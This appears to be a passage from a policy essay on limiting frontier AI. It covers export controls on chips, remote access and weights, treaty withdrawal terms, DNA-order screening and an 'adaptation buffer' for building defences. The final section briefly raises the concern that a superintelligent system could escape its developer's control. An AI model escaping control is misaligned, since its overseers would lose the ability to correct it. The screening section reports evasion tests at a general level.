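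Chipmaking equipment still looks like the best input to control. Just Security judges that controls on it impose meaningful costs and delays, although it thinks export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Controls on the chips themselves have had less effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong and much cheaper model by using memory better and training on synthetic data. Such efficiency gains make compute thresholds outdated, and the controls gave DeepSeek an extra reason to pursue them. The United States has since allowed sales to China of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, this eases Chinese companies' chip shortage but does not appear to slow China's effort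 to make its own chips.

A company that can't buy chips can often rent them, or pay for access to someone else's model. IST describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power. Such limits depend on knowing who the customer is. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parents as likely linked to the Chinese military. The export rules on AI didn't cover their subsidiaries, so an identity check that looked only at the company signing the contract would have approved them.

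Governments can control access to a model's weights only until someone publishes them. In January 2025 the US government announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and it treated open models separately, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, reports that the Trump administration announced plans that May to rescind the rule. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also concerned models whose weights the developer still held.

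China may now restrict what its own developers export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Until officials settle the final rules, exporters must register any transfer of these technologies. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the draft covers models trained with 10²⁶ operations, models with two trillion weights or more, and models that rank among the world's top ten. It would not restrict most access to hosted services. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, so developers may not yet know whether posting weights online will need a licence.

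If it does, China would be controlling the weights at the only point when anyone can. The ranking test also avoids the ageing problem, because the list changes as models improve. But it is better suited to protecting a commercial lead than to preventing harm, because a model that drops from tenth place to eleventh is as capable as it was before.

### What an agreement would need, and how it would end

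An international limit on AI would have to combine most of these measures, since restricting chips without restricting research only delays the result. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for the research side alone. Many have precedents. American regulators have stationed inspectors full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agreement could similarly place auditors inside AI companies. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, though no member has ever asked for one. Since 2010 the US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion, which suggests that rewards could also encourage people to report secret AI projects.

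Governments will also want to know how they could get out of an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none states the conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly say how a single country may leave. For AI, he recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe to resume. The limit on training could then rise in steps.

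Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up, members would therefore have time to leave and stay ahead. He notes that faster building would change the figure.

That notice period protects members from outsiders better than from one another. A member that withdraws may already have the data centres, chips and engineers, so its conversion time *C* after the four months could be close to zero. The other members would have to respond during the notice period, much as parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would if a country with a large stock of plutonium withdrew.

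Ending the agreement on schedule is also risky. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to expire may spend the last years preparing. If the research restrictions failed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after five years a training run of the same size would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today. Raising the limit suddenly would increase capabilities further. Raising it gradually, as Finke proposes, therefore seems wise, though officials would have to measure how much the algorithms had improved before choosing each step.

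### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists have had to deal with dangerous public knowledge for longer. Anyone can look up the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, and journals have printed the bird flu experiments in full. But a sequence is harmless until someone turns it into DNA, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialised companies.

A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee reviews it and asks who the customer is and what the work is for. A virologist at a known institute will probably get the order, but a stranger with no laboratory should not. Screening monitors purchases rather than ideas, as did the import reports that inspectors collected in Iraq. It also happens before delivery, so the company can refuse the order, and *R* is almost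 zero.

The rules on screening are weak. Many of the largest companies screen voluntarily as members of an industry group, and Britain has published guidance that isn't binding. In 2024 the United States adopted a policy that federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

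Tests have found serious gaps in screening. In an experiment approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers repaired it, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the test doesn't show how many would have been dangerous.

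The influenza test suggests that a buyer could succeed by trying several companies. If ten orders each have an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 89%. But an alarm stops the buyer only if the company tells the other companies or the police, because otherwise the buyer can order elsewhere. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, which need built-in screening, and some dangerous organisms can be obtained from nature without ordering any DNA.

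### Time to build defences

If thresholds become outdated and published models can run on a single server, monitoring can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments should use this delay to build defences. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive control as costs fall.

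The length of the buffer depends on the quickest route to the capability. If the first developer spends $1 billion on training, algorithms that improve threefold a year cut the cost to $10 million in 4.2 years. If chips also deliver a third more computing per dollar each year, it takes 3.3 years. But a company that publishes a comparable model, or a thief who steals the weights, can end the buffer within months. On this view, controls on chips, security for weights and limits on distillation are more useful than they might seem given how they leak, because even a partial delay gives defenders more time to work.

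Defenders may waste the time. American officials, for example, knew about the weaknesses in DNA screening and still let their own deadline pass. Some defences also take longer than any likely buffer. Software companies can repair a flaw in days, but the first Covid vaccines took about eleven months, even at record speed, and researchers could start only once they had identified the virus. A buffer is therefore more useful against cyberattacks than against a new disease, unless governments use it to prepare measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation and stockpiles of masks.

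Governments must also notice when the buffer begins. A developer may use a capable model internally for months before releasing it, and testers can miss an ability they don't know how to bring out. If the buffer is six months and officials take four to recognise the capability and agree on a response, defenders have two months left.

The draft treaty's supporters have a more basic objection, which is that a superintelligent system might escape its own developer's control. They fear the first copy could then do the harm, before the capability has spread to anyone else. Toner's proposal addresses misuse, where the first holder is usually a company that doesn't want the harm to happen. In that case, even an imperfect delay gives hospitals and software companies time to repair their systems. A delay would be little use against a system already out of control, so anyone who thinks such a system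 is likely has good reason to want limits on training it in the first place.
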